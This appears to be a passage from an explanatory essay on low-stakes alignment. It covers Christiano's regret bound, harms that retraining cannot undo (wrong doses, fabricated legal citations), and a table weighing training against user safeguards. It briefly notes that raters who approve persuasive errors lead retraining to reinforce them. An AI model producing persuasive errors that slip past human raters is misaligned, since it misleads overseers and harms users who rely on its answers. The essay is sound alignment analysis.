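*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes a setting in which retraining can deal with errors as they appear. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only care about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The model may behave badly when it gets a new kind of question, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up.

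More formally, let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the delay before the model can learn from a decision, counted in decisions, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a model that behaves as intended, to grow no faster than

ρ*k*√*T*

If *T* quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the average loss per decision halves. The limit is useful only if ρ*k*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

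Suppose a model answers 100,000 questions between rounds of training and gets 100 of them badly wrong. The next version can do better, but it can't undo the harm those answers have already done. If the model recommends films, 100 people have a dull evening, but if it recommends doses and the nurses follow them, 100 patients get the wrong dose.

A filed brief is less clear-cut. Before filing, the lawyer can delete a false citation in seconds. Afterwards, a court may let her file again, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they are right on the merits. Sometimes a higher court repairs the damage, as when Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in the case involving the prosecutor and the judge. But the client in *Flycatcher* lost by default. Even if such losses are tiny compared with all the good a model does, the benefits to other people don't make up for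 one client's loss.

Low stakes don't guarantee that retraining will work. Christiano assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, and he uses informal reasoning to extend his argument to neural networks. He also warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that people don't understand. If raters keep approving a persuasive error, retraining will reinforce it, even if each instance does little harm.

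### When to use both

These criteria give different answers for errors that look much alike.

| Error | Common across users? | Does the user know something raters don't? | When is the correction needed? | Can a miss be undone? | Where to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A citation in the wrong format | Yes | Rarely | Within months | Yes, cheaply | Training |
| A case that doesn't exist | Yes | No | Before filing | Sometimes, at a high cost | Both |
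| A real case that doesn't support the argument | Yes | Often | Before filing | Sometimes, at a high cost | Both, but mainly the lawyer's check |
| A dose that ignores failing kidneys | Probably | Sometimes | Before the patient gets it | Often not | Both |
| A dose that ignores a change in dialysis last night | No | Yes | Before the patient gets it | Often not | User safeguard |

Using both a training signal and a user safeguard is redundant when a missed error does almost no harm, as with formatting, or when the second check repeats the first. Suppose a developer trains a model with a program that checks whether each reference, such as "15 F.3d 1338", exists in a legal database. A law firm then buys a citation checker that does the same. One of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in the brief is a citation to *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338. The reference exists, so both programs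 accept it. A lawyer who opens the page will see that it belongs to a different case, *Cinel v. Connick*.
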